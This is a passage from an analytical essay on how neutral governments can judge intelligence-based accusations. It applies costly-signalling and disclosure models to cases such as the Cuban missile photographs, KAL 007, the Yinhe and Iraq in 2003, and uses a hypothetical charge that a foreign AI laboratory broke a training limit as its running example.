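
A fabricator does have something to lose if others can expose it. Suppose again that being believed is worth 10 to a liar, and that exposure would cost it 30 in lost trust, cancelled cooperation or political trouble at home. If p is the chance of exposure, the lie is worth

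10 − 30p

on average, which is positive until p reaches one third.

| Chance of exposure | Average value of the lie | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | More than 100 |
| 25 percent | 2.5 | More than 40 |
| One third | 0 | More than 30 |
| 50 percent | −5 | More than 20 |

In this calculation, the liar keeps its gain of 10 even after exposure, as A would if B's laboratory had already lost its lead because of a halt. If exposure also cancelled the gain, lying would stop being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached one in four.

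This penalty is a tied-hands cost, and it can satisfy Spence's condition because it falls mainly on false claims. But it works only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. If nobody checks, neither a penalty of 30 nor one of 3,000 will deter a liar.

An honest accuser runs a risk too, because a true claim can look false. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, discusses the American allegation that Russia was planning a propaganda film. If no film appeared, the intelligence might have been wrong, or Russia might have dropped the plan because Washington had publicised it. A liar could always offer the second explanation, and an honest government that offered it might not be believed. This kind of penalty is therefore poorly suited to claims about another state's plans, and better suited to claims about things that already exist and that B cannot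 easily remove.

The penalty also has to fall on the people who decide. An official who expects to leave office before the truth comes out might feel only a third of it, which reduces it from 30 to 10 and makes lying worthwhile unless exposure is certain. But governments face the same audience year after year, so they can invest in a reputation, unlike the job applicants in Spence's model, who appear too rarely to do so.

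If the prospect of exposure stops A from lying, C has less reason to keep checking, and once C stops, A has more reason to lie again. It helps if others have their own reasons to check. B would want to expose a false charge, journalists would want the story, and an outside body may have a standing duty to inspect.

Imperfect checking still helps. If the fear of exposure halved the 30 percent chance that rivalry drives A, C's confidence after an accusation would rise from 43 to 56 percent. C would vote yes only if the chance of rivalry fell to about 3.5 percent, so exposure would have to deter nearly nine in ten accusers driven by rivalry.

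### Two sets of photographs at the United Nations

Adlai Stevenson presented photographs about Cuba at the UN twice in eighteen months, and the first presentation was false. On 15 April 1961, aircraft bombed Cuban airfields to prepare for the Bay of Pigs landing by CIA-trained exiles. Stevenson told a UN committee that the pilots were defectors from Fidel Castro's air force, and held up a picture of a bomber with Cuban markings that had landed in Florida. The CIA had arranged the markings and the pilot's story without telling Stevenson. Reporters noticed that the aircraft had a solid metal nose, while Castro's bombers of that type had transparent ones, and the story was discredited within days.

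Stevenson believed the story, but his sincerity was no evidence that it was true, because others had deceived him. The detail in the photograph helped expose the lie, so a fabricator who adds detail to look convincing also raises the chance of exposure. The planners went ahead anyway, presumably because the story had to hold only until the landing two days later. Even with a 90 percent chance of exposure and a penalty of 30, a lie is worth telling if its benefit exceeds the expected penalty of 27.

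The second set came from a U-2 spy plane that crossed Cuba on 14 October 1962 and took 928 pictures in about six minutes. Sherman Kent, a CIA officer who helped brief allied leaders, describes what followed in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972). By the evening of 15 October, American photo interpreters were confident they had found Soviet missiles able to reach the United States. On 22 October, hours before President Kennedy announced the discovery, American envoys took the pictures to London, Paris, Bonn and Ottawa. Stevenson showed photographs to the UN Security Council at its 1025th meeting, on 25 October (*Security Council official records, 17th year*, 1962).

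The public saw less than the allied leaders did. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer in London, had permission to show the pictures on British television if he removed the locations and did not reveal the number of sites. In Paris, Kent cut off the headings and the small orientation maps, and declined to tell a journalist how high the aircraft was when it took the pictures.

Accounts differ on how much the release damaged American intelligence. In an article for Good Authority, Carnegie and Carson say that it did considerable damage to sources and methods, and they cite declassified memos but don't specify the damage. Harrington points out that the Soviets already knew about the U-2 and its capabilities, which probably made the decision easier. Both could be right, since Moscow had shot down a U-2 in 1960 but may not have known how much American interpreters could get from its film. Outsiders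 in 1962 could not measure the damage.

Washington did not disclose its most vulnerable source, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the Americans and the British. His role became public only later. The photographs could not have led to his arrest, because the Soviet authorities arrested him on 22 October, before Stevenson showed them, and executed him the following May. Heitchue (2022) adds that refugees, other agents and intercepted communications also informed the American assessment. The public case included none of this intelligence, and the allied governments accepted the finding without it.

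### Why the allies believed the 1962 photographs

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the pictures for a few seconds and said that if Kennedy was convinced, that was good enough for him. Charles de Gaulle told the American envoy, Dean Acheson, that he needed no evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent someone as eminent as Acheson to misinform him. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was attentive and unsurprised. John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, had been worried about how to convince the UN of the threat, and the photographs seem to have reassured him. According to Kent, these leaders were really judging the word of Kennedy and his envoys.

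An untrained viewer could make out hardly anything in the pictures of the missile sites. Kent admits that one of them might have shown a field cleared for a farm. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, had feared that Kennedy was confusing anti-aircraft missiles with offensive ones. He gave up this doubt after Cooper took him through the evidence, but he still depended on Cooper to identify the objects in the pictures.

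The sceptics had other reasons for changing their minds. Almost all British newspapers were doubtful on the morning of 23 October, and some recalled earlier American intelligence failures over Cuba. André Fontaine of *Le Monde* wrote that American intelligence services sometimes made mistakes. When Kent met Fontaine and offered to abandon the briefing if Fontaine suspected a fabrication, Fontaine replied that he was prepared to believe the pictures because Castro had complained publicly of American aircraft over Cuba. His next article grudgingly accepted that the missiles were there, citing Castro's complaint and the fact that the British government and press believed the photographs. Castro had confirmed only the flights, not the missiles, but he had no wish to help Washington, and his complaint did more to persuade Fontaine than any American sacrifice did.

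Kent's account has limits as evidence because he took part in the briefings and nearly all the officials he describes were allies. He also claims, without citing a survey, that most people around the world accepted the story and that critics objected only to the risks of American policy. At the UN, alignment mattered a good deal. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador, told Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the United Nations V. A. Zorin* (1962) that Romania had fully supported the Soviet position on 24 October. The next day he reminded the Council of the false photograph from 1961 and ridiculed the new ones. The Council adjourned without voting on whether the missiles existed.

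Stevenson answered Zorin by asking whether Cuba would let a UN team visit the sites, and said that the Americans could direct it to them. This was a better reason to believe him than any damage the disclosure did to the U-2 programme. The missile sites were large and fixed, so if Washington had invented them, Moscow or Havana could have humiliated it by taking neutral observers to an empty field. With the Americans preparing to stop Soviet ships, the chance of exposure would have been high and the penalty enormous. De Gaulle's remark about Acheson briefly expresses the same reasoning. It gave him grounds to think that the Americans were sincere, and he also had grounds to trust their conclusion because the photo interpreters were skilled.

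The administration hid its promise to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, as Holland (2005) describes in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. A government that tells the truth where others can check may still mislead them where they can't, so C should estimate the chance of exposure separately for each claim.

### When intelligence methods age quickly

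Riemer, in *Official public intelligence disclosure as a tool of foreign policy*, describes governments' public release of intelligence as an old practice that is becoming more common. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that policymakers see the pre-emptive releases about Ukraine as a possible model for dealing with China.

A formal model presented in June 2026 at the British International Studies Association conference treats disclosure as a costly signal and weighs five categories of benefit against four of cost. Its main innovation is to discount the cost of revealing an intelligence method by how quickly the method becomes obsolete, since a state gives up little by revealing one that will soon stop working. The paper compares the model with cases from 1950 to 2022 and concludes that disclosures follow predictable patterns and will become more frequent.

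How quickly a method loses its value can determine whether A gains from a release that destroys it. Suppose a method yields intelligence worth 1 this year. If it keeps 90 percent of its value from each year to the next, keeping it secret is worth 10 to A in total. If it keeps only half, the total is 2. A release that is worth 5 to A and destroys the method would leave A worse off in the first case and better off in the second.

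Collecting intelligence on AI probably involves many methods of the second kind, because laboratories often replace their AI models, software and security arrangements. The model therefore gives some reason to expect more releases about AI. The effect should be weaker for human sources, since an informant at a laboratory may stay useful through several generations of AI models.

These releases do the accuser less harm, but that doesn't by itself make them less convincing. As with lost sources, a fabricator never suffered the harm, so reducing it gives fabricators no new advantage. It may even help C, because honest accusers will stay silent less often. If A accuses in 90 percent of true cases instead of half, and false accusations stay at 5 percent, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 18 and C's confidence after an accusation rises from 71 to 82 percent. But A might also publish weaker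 intelligence if disclosure does it less harm. If false accusations doubled to 10 percent, the ratio would fall to 9 and C's confidence to 69 percent.

I think the more serious problem is that the evidence may disappear as quickly as the method. The Cuban missile sites stayed in place for weeks, but a laboratory can delete an unpublished model in an afternoon, and an accuser who knows this has less reason to fear being caught in a lie. In the example above, lying becomes worthwhile again if the chance of being caught drops below one third. Open-weight models are less of a problem, since others can test at least some claims about them long afterwards.

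A could instead choose a cost that C can see it incur. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of installment costs include sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for chips in data centres. These signal a state's own intentions, but they could also help C judge A's motive for accusing B. Suppose a halt in B is worth 10 to A, and A offers to put its own laboratories under the same limit and the same checks. If A fears the technology, it might lose 4 by accepting the limit and still be 6 ahead. If A wants a commercial lead, it might lose 12, which is more than it gains from the halt.

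The offer would then satisfy Spence's condition if A kept to it. Quek warns that a sender may later stop bearing installment costs, so C should treat completed inspections as stronger evidence than a promise to allow them.

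## What an audience infers from the evidence that is held back

An honest accuser may lose a source or method by publishing its evidence, so it usually publishes only part. State C must then guess how strong the rest is. It might reasonably assume the hidden evidence is weak, since A would have wanted to show anything strong. Economists have worked out the conditions under which that inference is sound, and intelligence does not meet most of them.

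### Why silence would normally count against A

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the buyer, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

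To apply this to A, suppose C chooses how strongly to support the charge on a scale from 0 to 1. A's file would justify some level of support if C saw it, and C considers every level equally likely beforehand. If C knew nothing about the file, it would choose 0.5. A wants as much support as it can get.

If accusers show their files only when the files are worth more than 0.8, the files held back are worth 0.4 on average, so C gives a silent accuser 0.4. An accuser with a file worth 0.5 would then do better to show it. Once every accuser with a file worth more than 0.4 does so, C gives a silent accuser only 0.2, and an accuser with a file worth 0.3 has a reason to show it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until C gives a silent accuser nothing, because the average file held back is always weaker than the best one.

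The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If A says that the laboratory used "at least 10,000 chips", C should conclude that it used 10,000, since A would have given any higher figure it could prove.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that a decision-maker may not need rival parties to bring out the facts. A decision-maker who reasons strategically, and who knows the subject and what the sender wants, can learn everything from a single biased party. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge, competition between biased parties is not generally enough, although it helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

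C may know roughly what A wants but knows much less about what A's services could have collected. It will not notice that an intercept is missing if it doesn't know anyone was listening. B's interests are opposed to A's, and B would publish anything that weakened the charge, but it cannot publish A's file. Its best way to rebut the charge may be to allow access to the laboratory, which it has other reasons to refuse.

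Milgrom's result also requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the buyer be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". No foreign ministry can verify that statement from an intelligence service.

### How much evidence a cost can hide

Accounting researchers found the same problem with company managers, who often keep quiet despite the unravelling argument. Verrecchia explained their silence in a 1983 model, which he recounts in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), by assuming that disclosure has a cost, such as helping competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a simple version that applies equally well to A.

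Let c be what A loses by showing its file, measured on the same scale as C's support. Showing a file worth x leaves A with x − c. Hiding it earns A the average value of all the files that accusers hide. Let T be the value of the file at which A is indifferent. Accusers hide everything below T, and those files are worth T/2 on average, so

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

| Cost of disclosure c | Files that accusers hide | Support C gives to silence |
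|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those worth less than 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Those worth less than 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Those worth less than 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

At a cost of 0.5, even an accuser with a perfect file would gain nothing by showing it, so C keeps its original view when A stays silent. At lower costs, silence still counts against A, but less as the cost rises.

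Governments do keep strong evidence secret for this reason. Before the 1960 presidential election, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. According to Carnegie and Carson's article for Good Authority, President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs showing that it did not, but chose not to release them. Anyone who inferred from his silence that he had no such evidence was wrong.

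The harm from disclosure, c, can also fall over time. If B finds and arrests A's informant, A no longer has that source to protect. If c dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, accusers would hide only files worth less than 0.2, and C should think much less of an accuser who still showed nothing. C can therefore ask again a year later, particularly if A's methods go out of date quickly.

Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it assumes the sender loses the same amount by disclosing any evidence. This is a serious flaw for intelligence, because the best evidence may come from the source whose loss would hurt A most. Suppose C assigns silence a value of 0.35. An accuser with a satellite picture worth 0.5 will publish it if doing so loses only 0.05. An accuser with an informant's file worth 0.9 will keep it secret if publishing it means losing an informant worth 0.6, since the remaining 0.3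 is less than the value of silence. C would therefore see only the weaker evidence.

### When C does not know whether A has anything more

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, A has another reason to stay silent, even if disclosure itself does it no harm. Suppose there is a probability p that A has no file, and that A cannot prove it has none. If A has a bad file, it can then stay quiet and hope C thinks it has no file.

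An accuser with no file leaves C at 0.5. Silent accusers are therefore a mixture of those with nothing, whom C would support at 0.5, and those with files below T, whom it would support at T/2 on average. The accuser at the threshold is indifferent, so T must equal the average over the whole mixture:

T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

The solution is T = √p/(1 + √p), where T is the value below which accusers hide a file. If p is 25 percent, they hide every file worth less than a third. If p is 1 percent, they still hide every file worth less than 0.09.

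However large p is, T stays below 0.5. An accuser whose file would raise C's support gains nothing by being mistaken for one with no file, so it would show the file if disclosure did it no harm. So if A claims that its hidden evidence is strong, it must also be claiming that disclosure would harm it or that C could not verify the evidence even after seeing it. C should ask which of these A is claiming and how A knows it is true.

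Officials sometimes leave it unclear whether further evidence exists, as Christopher Yeaw did over the alleged Chinese nuclear test. Because he refused to answer, his audience could not tell whether Washington was protecting strong additional evidence, had only weak evidence, or had none.

### What "we cannot show more" is worth

Accusers usually say they are holding evidence back because releasing it would harm sources. This is true of some accusers with strong evidence, but any accuser with weak evidence can say it too.

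The vote on whether to halt training in B can show how much A's claim to have more evidence is worth. C initially puts the chance that the laboratory crossed the trigger at 20 percent. Suppose A would make the accusation whatever the facts, and would always add that it had more evidence. If the laboratory crossed the trigger, there is a 60 percent chance that A's secret file is strong. If it did not, there is a 3 percent chance that the file is strong by mistake. Seeing a strong file would multiply C's odds by 20 and raise its estimate to 83 percent. If A refuses to show the file, C's response depends on what share of strong files A would be unable to show.

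| Strong files that A could not show | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | C's confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 9 percent |
| Half | 0.71 | 15 percent |
| Three quarters | 0.86 | 18 percent |
| All | 1 | 20 percent |

In the third row, for example, A refuses in 85 percent of cases if the laboratory is guilty. These are the 40 percent in which it has no strong file, plus three quarters of the 60 percent in which it has one. If the laboratory is innocent, A refuses in about 99 percent of cases.

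At best, the plea leaves C's confidence unchanged. C gives the hidden part an average value, because it may be a strong file that A cannot release or a weak one that A would rather not. C is reasoning correctly from what it can see, but an A with a strong file will find this infuriating, because it knows that C would be 83 percent confident if it could read the file.

### The State Department briefing of February 2022

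On 3 February 2022 Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, announced that Russia was planning to fabricate a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. He said one option was a propaganda film with corpses, false explosions and actors playing mourners. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. According to the State Department transcript (2022), Price answered that this was intelligence the government had declassified. When Lee asked where the declassified information was, Price replied, "I just delivered it", and offered him a printout of the opening statement.

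Officials had declassified a conclusion, but Lee wanted the material that supported it. Price said that the government protects sources and methods when it declassifies intelligence. That may well have been why the government withheld the material, but it gave listeners no more reason to believe the claim. His assurance that the government declassifies information only when it is confident in it did not help either, since any accuser would say the same.

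Price also said that the purpose was to deter Russia, which probably explains why the release contained so little evidence. Russia already knew its own plans, so the statement could have been an adequate warning even if it gave everyone else, including neutral governments, too little proof.

When Lee persisted, Price suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments could find solace in Russian information. But a listener could doubt the American claim without believing Moscow, and Lee had said he was not denying the claim. A tearline, the part of an intelligence report written for wider release, could have given such a listener more without naming anyone. It might have included the analysts' level of confidence, whether they relied on one source or several, and whether Britain had collected its own evidence.

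Russia invaded three weeks later. The invasion confirmed Washington's general warning but is only weak evidence for the claim about the film, because Russia could have invaded without planning one.

### When every item is true and the selection misleads

Accusers often release only a few items from a file. A second version of Milgrom's model covers this case. In it, the buyer can take in only a limited number of the salesman's observations, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every observation he hasn't seen is no better than the worst one he has seen. But the buyer knows how many observations there are, while C usually doesn't know how many items are in the file.

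Suppose A has intercepted several conversations at the laboratory. Each has a 60 percent chance of sounding incriminating if the laboratory crossed the trigger and a 30 percent chance if it did not, independently of the others. A publishes three incriminating conversations whenever it has at least three. If C takes them for a random sample, each one doubles C's odds that the laboratory crossed the trigger. Together they multiply the odds by 8, and C's confidence rises from 20 to 67 percent. The correct multiplier depends on how many conversations A had to choose from.

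| Conversations A intercepted | Likelihood ratio of the three it published | C's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 67 percent |
| 5 | 4.2 | 51 percent |
| 10 | 1.6 | 29 percent |
| 20 | 1.04 | 21 percent |

With 20 conversations to choose from, A would almost certainly find three that sounded incriminating even if the laboratory were innocent. The published conversations are genuine in every row, so authenticating them would not help C.

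The full file might clear the laboratory. If A had ten conversations and the other seven sounded innocent, the ratio for all ten would be about 0.16, and C's confidence would fall to 4 percent. A could have raised C's confidence to 67 percent by publishing three true items from a file that supports the opposite conclusion. Real conversations are rarely independent, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

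Carnegie and Carson describe a dispute of this kind in the 1980s. The Reagan administration released some aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America without explaining where and how it had taken them, and Democrats said the administration had selected them for political purposes. Studying the released photographs more closely could not have settled whether this was true.

### The tapes of flight 007

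On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Moscow did not at first admit responsibility. On 6 September Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador to the United Nations, played the Security Council a Japanese listening station's recording of Soviet pilots speaking by radio during the interception. One pilot reported that he had launched his missiles and destroyed the target. That same day, the Soviet government acknowledged that its fighter had stopped the flight.

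Kirkpatrick also used the recording to accuse the Soviets of knowingly deciding to destroy a civilian airliner. She noted that the pilots never raised the question of the aircraft's identity, and that the one who fired did not mention warning shots. But the Council heard only the pilots, not the ground controllers who had given them their orders.

Five days later the State Department corrected its transcript. Its linguists had listened to the recording again and made out the pilot saying he was firing cannon bursts, more than five minutes before he launched the missiles. The mistake may have been honest, since the recording was poor. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The Target Is Destroyed* (1986) that US Air Force intelligence had concluded very soon after the shooting that the Soviets had misidentified the airliner. Washington did not include that assessment in its case.

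Fuller records emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia released the controllers' communications and the airliner's flight recorders. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, reported in 1993 that Soviet air defence staff had assumed the airliner was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane and had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it. The Soviet pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said in later interviews that he had recognised the aircraft as a civilian type but had not told his controllers.

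A careful neutral government in 1983 would have reached different conclusions about Kirkpatrick's two charges. The pilot's report of a destroyed target was overwhelming evidence that the Soviets had shot the aircraft down. It revealed little about whether their commanders knew what the aircraft was, because a pilot would say "target" in either case. The missing half of the conversation bore directly on what the commanders knew, so its absence should have mattered much more to the second charge than to the first.

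### What C can ask for

C can start by asking how A chose what to release. It is far more useful for A to say that it has published every intercept from one radio channel between two stated times than to say that it has published the relevant ones. If A won't release the rest, it can say how many items it has and roughly how many count against its claim. C might also ask whether any American-style confidence rating applied to the whole file or only to the published part, and whether any agency dissented.

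It helps if A fixes the rule for releases before it knows what it will find. Verrecchia cites a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which limiting a sender's discretion can increase how much information it communicates. In the ten-conversation example, a commitment to publish the first three would give C a random sample, and if all three were incriminating, the ratio really would be 8.

C could instead choose some of the conversations to be released. If A had published the only three incriminating conversations out of ten, any other that C chose would sound innocent. A might refuse some choices to protect a source, and C could not tell whether a refusal was necessary unless somebody it trusted read the file in confidence. A could also defeat the test by leaving awkward conversations off the list C chose from.

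C should ask B similar questions, since B may have the missing records. An accused state may withhold evidence that would clear it of the worst charge because the same evidence would support a lesser one. In 1983 Moscow had its controllers' communications and soon recovered the flight recorders, but it hid the recovery for nearly a decade. The communications would have supported its claim that it had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane, but they would also have revealed how little its commanders did to check.

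## How past claims by the releasing service are counted

If a state will not release the evidence behind a claim, other states can still check whether its earlier claims proved accurate. A study by the research institute RAND on who should investigate cyberattacks lists "a track record of accuracy and precision" among the things that make a finding credible. But a state with an accurate record may be truthful, or it may be building credibility for a later false claim about something more important.

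### Telling the truth on small matters

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. In the basic version, the sender either shares the receiver's aims or opposes them. The sender makes repeated reports, and the receiver learns after each one whether it was true. A friendly sender always tells the truth. A hostile sender often does too, because it benefits from being believed later, but it lies when the stakes are high enough to make up for the credibility it will lose, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

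For example, suppose that credibility is worth 1 to a hostile A in each ordinary year, and that A values each future year at 90 percent of the one before. Its credibility from next year onwards is then worth 9. A should therefore tell the truth if lying this year would gain it 5 more than the truth, but lie if the extra gain would be 20, however good its record is.

In Sobel's model, a friendly sender never makes a mistake, so one false report exposes an enemy. Intelligence services do make mistakes, so C must treat a false report as evidence of dishonesty, not proof. Suppose C initially thinks A is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. A makes ten low-stakes claims, such as the position of a warship, and all ten prove true. An honest A would always get such claims right, while an opportunist would tell the truth about each one 90 percent of the time and so have a 35 percent chance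 (0.9^10) of producing the same record. C's confidence that A is honest therefore rises from 50 to 74 percent.

A then makes a high-stakes accusation that proves false. An honest A would mistakenly accuse an innocent party 10 percent of the time, while an opportunist would accuse one 60 percent of the time. Because an opportunist is six times as likely to make a false accusation, C's confidence in A's honesty falls from 74 to 32 percent. A would need 17 more accurate small claims to restore it.

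Accurate small claims count for even less if an opportunist had little reason to lie about them. If an opportunist would have told the truth 99 percent of the time, ten accurate claims raise C's confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. C should therefore give most weight to occasions when an opportunist would have gained by lying.

A's reputation affects C's vote on the laboratory through f, the probability that A makes the charge when it is false. If A always makes the charge when it is true, the same error rates give these results.

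| C's confidence that A is honest | f | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | C's confidence in the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.10 | 10 | 71 percent |
| 74 percent | 0.23 | 4.4 | 52 percent |
| 32 percent | 0.44 | 2.3 | 36 percent |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 29 percent |

The false accusation costs A 16 points of belief in its next charge.

### The American record as a sceptic might count it

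An official from China or a non-aligned state deciding how far to trust the next American release would probably think of these four cases.

| Case | What Washington claimed | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Yinhe, 1993 | A Chinese ship was taking ingredients for poison gas to Iran | Chinese and Saudi inspectors, with Americans watching | Neither chemical was on board |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | A factory in Sudan was linked to nerve gas | No independent body with access to the American evidence | No official verdict |
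| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | Tunnels in North Korea might be for nuclear work | American visitors, twice | Empty tunnels |
| Iraq, 2003 | Iraq had kept banned weapons and was seeking nuclear ones | UN inspectors, then American search teams after the invasion | No stockpiles |

Beijing has used the Yinhe case more directly than any other. John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalls in an interview in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that American officials regarded the intelligence as "solid gold". They waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before confronting Beijing because they feared that someone would remove the evidence. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it because there was no room between the containers to move the doors. When inspectors opened it at Dammam, in Saudi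 Arabia, they found toys and ballpoint pens.

The inspectors searched all 600 containers on the Yinhe, according to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1993). Beijing then demanded a formal apology and $13 million. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that a State Department spokesman would only call the episode "unfortunate". Tkacik says Chinese officials have cited the Yinhe ever since as a reason not to listen to American intelligence.

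The original report may have been accurate when an American agent sent it. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua, a former senior engineer in China's missile programme, said that the chemicals had been on the ship's loading list until Chinese customs barred their export, and that the government had learned of the shipment by intercepting the agent's report. Hua relied on unnamed sources in China, so his account is far from proof. Tkacik could not tell whether China had set a trap or the Americans had been unlucky. Some US officials suggested that the crew had got rid of the cargo before the search, which the shipping line called "absolutely impossible", according to SCMP's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*.

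How C should treat the next accusation depends on which explanation is right. If the report was out of date, C should be wary of American claims about moving cargo but has less reason to doubt claims about a building. If China planted the story, C should worry about any claim that rests on what the accused state's officials let slip.

The official would be wrong to record the Al-Shifa claim as a proven falsehood. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after the bombings of American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. US officials said that a soil sample contained Empta, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. A clandestine agent had collected the soil, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Another report in the newspaper (1998) noted that Al-Shifa had not been among the several sites in Sudan under suspicion.

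Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, wrote that officials had released almost nothing about the test. They had supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack and analysed it a month later. As Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out, such a sample could show only that Empta had been present months earlier. WSWS (1999), a socialist outlet opposed to the strike, reported that the security firm Kroll Associates had found no sign of secret activity at the factory, but Kroll's work formed part of the case for the factory's owner.

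Washington could have settled part of the dispute by giving some of the soil to an independent laboratory. According to Human Rights Watch, it refused to do so and also rejected Sudan's call for a Security Council investigation. The Mail & Guardian reports that Washington considered an investigation unnecessary because it believed its intelligence had already proved the case. Officials had disclosed that an agent took the sample, so a second test would probably have revealed little more about the source. When disclosure would do the accuser so little harm, C can reasonably hold the refusal against it.

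The suspicion about Kumchang-ri was weaker from the start. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the excavation was large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. A South Korean opposition politician made the boldest claim, that North Korea would soon be able to make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. Washington officially raised "concerns". Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy, and called for an inspection.

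North Korea at first said it stored food at Geumchang-ri and demanded $300 million for access. It later received 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about that much, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. A 14-member American team spent two days underground in May 1999. The State Department's report, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), said most of the tunnels were bare rock and nobody seemed to have installed any equipment. It concluded that the site did not violate the 1994 Agreed Framework, which barred North Korea from building new reactors of the kind that could supply plutonium for weapons.

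The tunnels at Kumchang-ri were empty, so inspecting them could not show what North Korea meant to put there. The American experts judged the layout unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but said the site could hold one after substantial modifications. The site was unchanged at a second visit in May 2000. C should count Kumchang-ri against the accuracy of American suspicions but in favour of American honesty, because Washington published a finding that embarrassed its intelligence officials.

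### How four governments answered Powell

Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 included spy photographs and recordings of intercepted conversations. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, replied that nobody could establish that the recordings were genuine, according to ReliefWeb's *Refuting US charges in Security Council, Iraq reaffirms commitment to UN inspections*.

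China, France, Russia and Germany did not call the evidence false. RFE/RL reports that Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister, wanted to give the UN inspectors more time and said that the Council had to avoid war while there was the "slightest hope" of a political settlement. Dominique de Villepin of France said that Powell's report deserved closer analysis. He proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors and, according to UN News, accepted force as a last resort. Igor Ivanov of Russia argued that Powell's information showed why inspections should continue. In remarks quoted in MEED's *Powell's damning indictment fails to sway doubters*, he pointed out that the resolution governing the inspections set no deadline. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, said that the information partly matched what German intelligence had found.

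These replies are consistent with governments that gave the evidence some weight but set a much higher standard for starting a war than for sending more inspectors. The four governments avoided acting on a false claim, but their replies don't suggest that they had recognized it as false. Germany's partial agreement also wasn't fully independent. An important source for Powell's claim about mobile biological laboratories was an Iraqi defector whom German intelligence had questioned, so Berlin and Washington were partly repeating the same man's story.

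### Dishonest or merely wrong

A hostile observer would count all four cases as false accusations. With the error rates used above, each false accusation divides the odds that A is honest by six, so four would lower C's estimate of that chance from even to less than one in a thousand. A fairer observer would count the Yinhe and Iraq as false, leave Al-Shifa open, and treat Kumchang-ri as a suspicion that Washington tested and dropped. Two false accusations would still leave C only 3 percent confident that A is honest.

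That low figure depends on the assumption that honest services rarely accuse innocent parties. If an honest service would do so 40 percent of the time, the same two failures would leave C 31 percent confident in A's honesty. An accuser can therefore defend its honesty by admitting that it is often wrong, but this does little to make its next accusation credible. Even if C knew that A was honest, this error rate would give the accusation a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and leave C 38 percent confident in the charge.

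*The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper about delegating decisions to AI systems, notes that Sobel and most later theorists give the sender only one hidden trait, and it models two, honesty and ability. A model of intelligence services also needs both traits, because dishonesty and poor ability call for different remedies. A penalty for lying may discourage an opportunist, but it won't correct the mistake of an analyst who trusts an outdated report.

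An accuser's stated confidence also matters. A service that says it is 70 percent sure should be wrong three times in ten, so a state judging its record would be unfair to hold each of those errors against it. Being wrong about "solid gold" intelligence should therefore hurt a service's reputation more than being wrong about a suspicion over tunnels. The state can make this distinction only if the service stated its confidence before anyone checked the claim.

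### Why failures are easier to remember

American intelligence has also supported accusations that proved right. The Soviet Union did put missiles in Cuba, a Soviet fighter did shoot down the Korean airliner in 1983, and Russia did invade Ukraine in 2022. Counting only the Yinhe, Al-Shifa, Kumchang-ri and Iraq, all well-known embarrassments, cannot show how often Washington is wrong.

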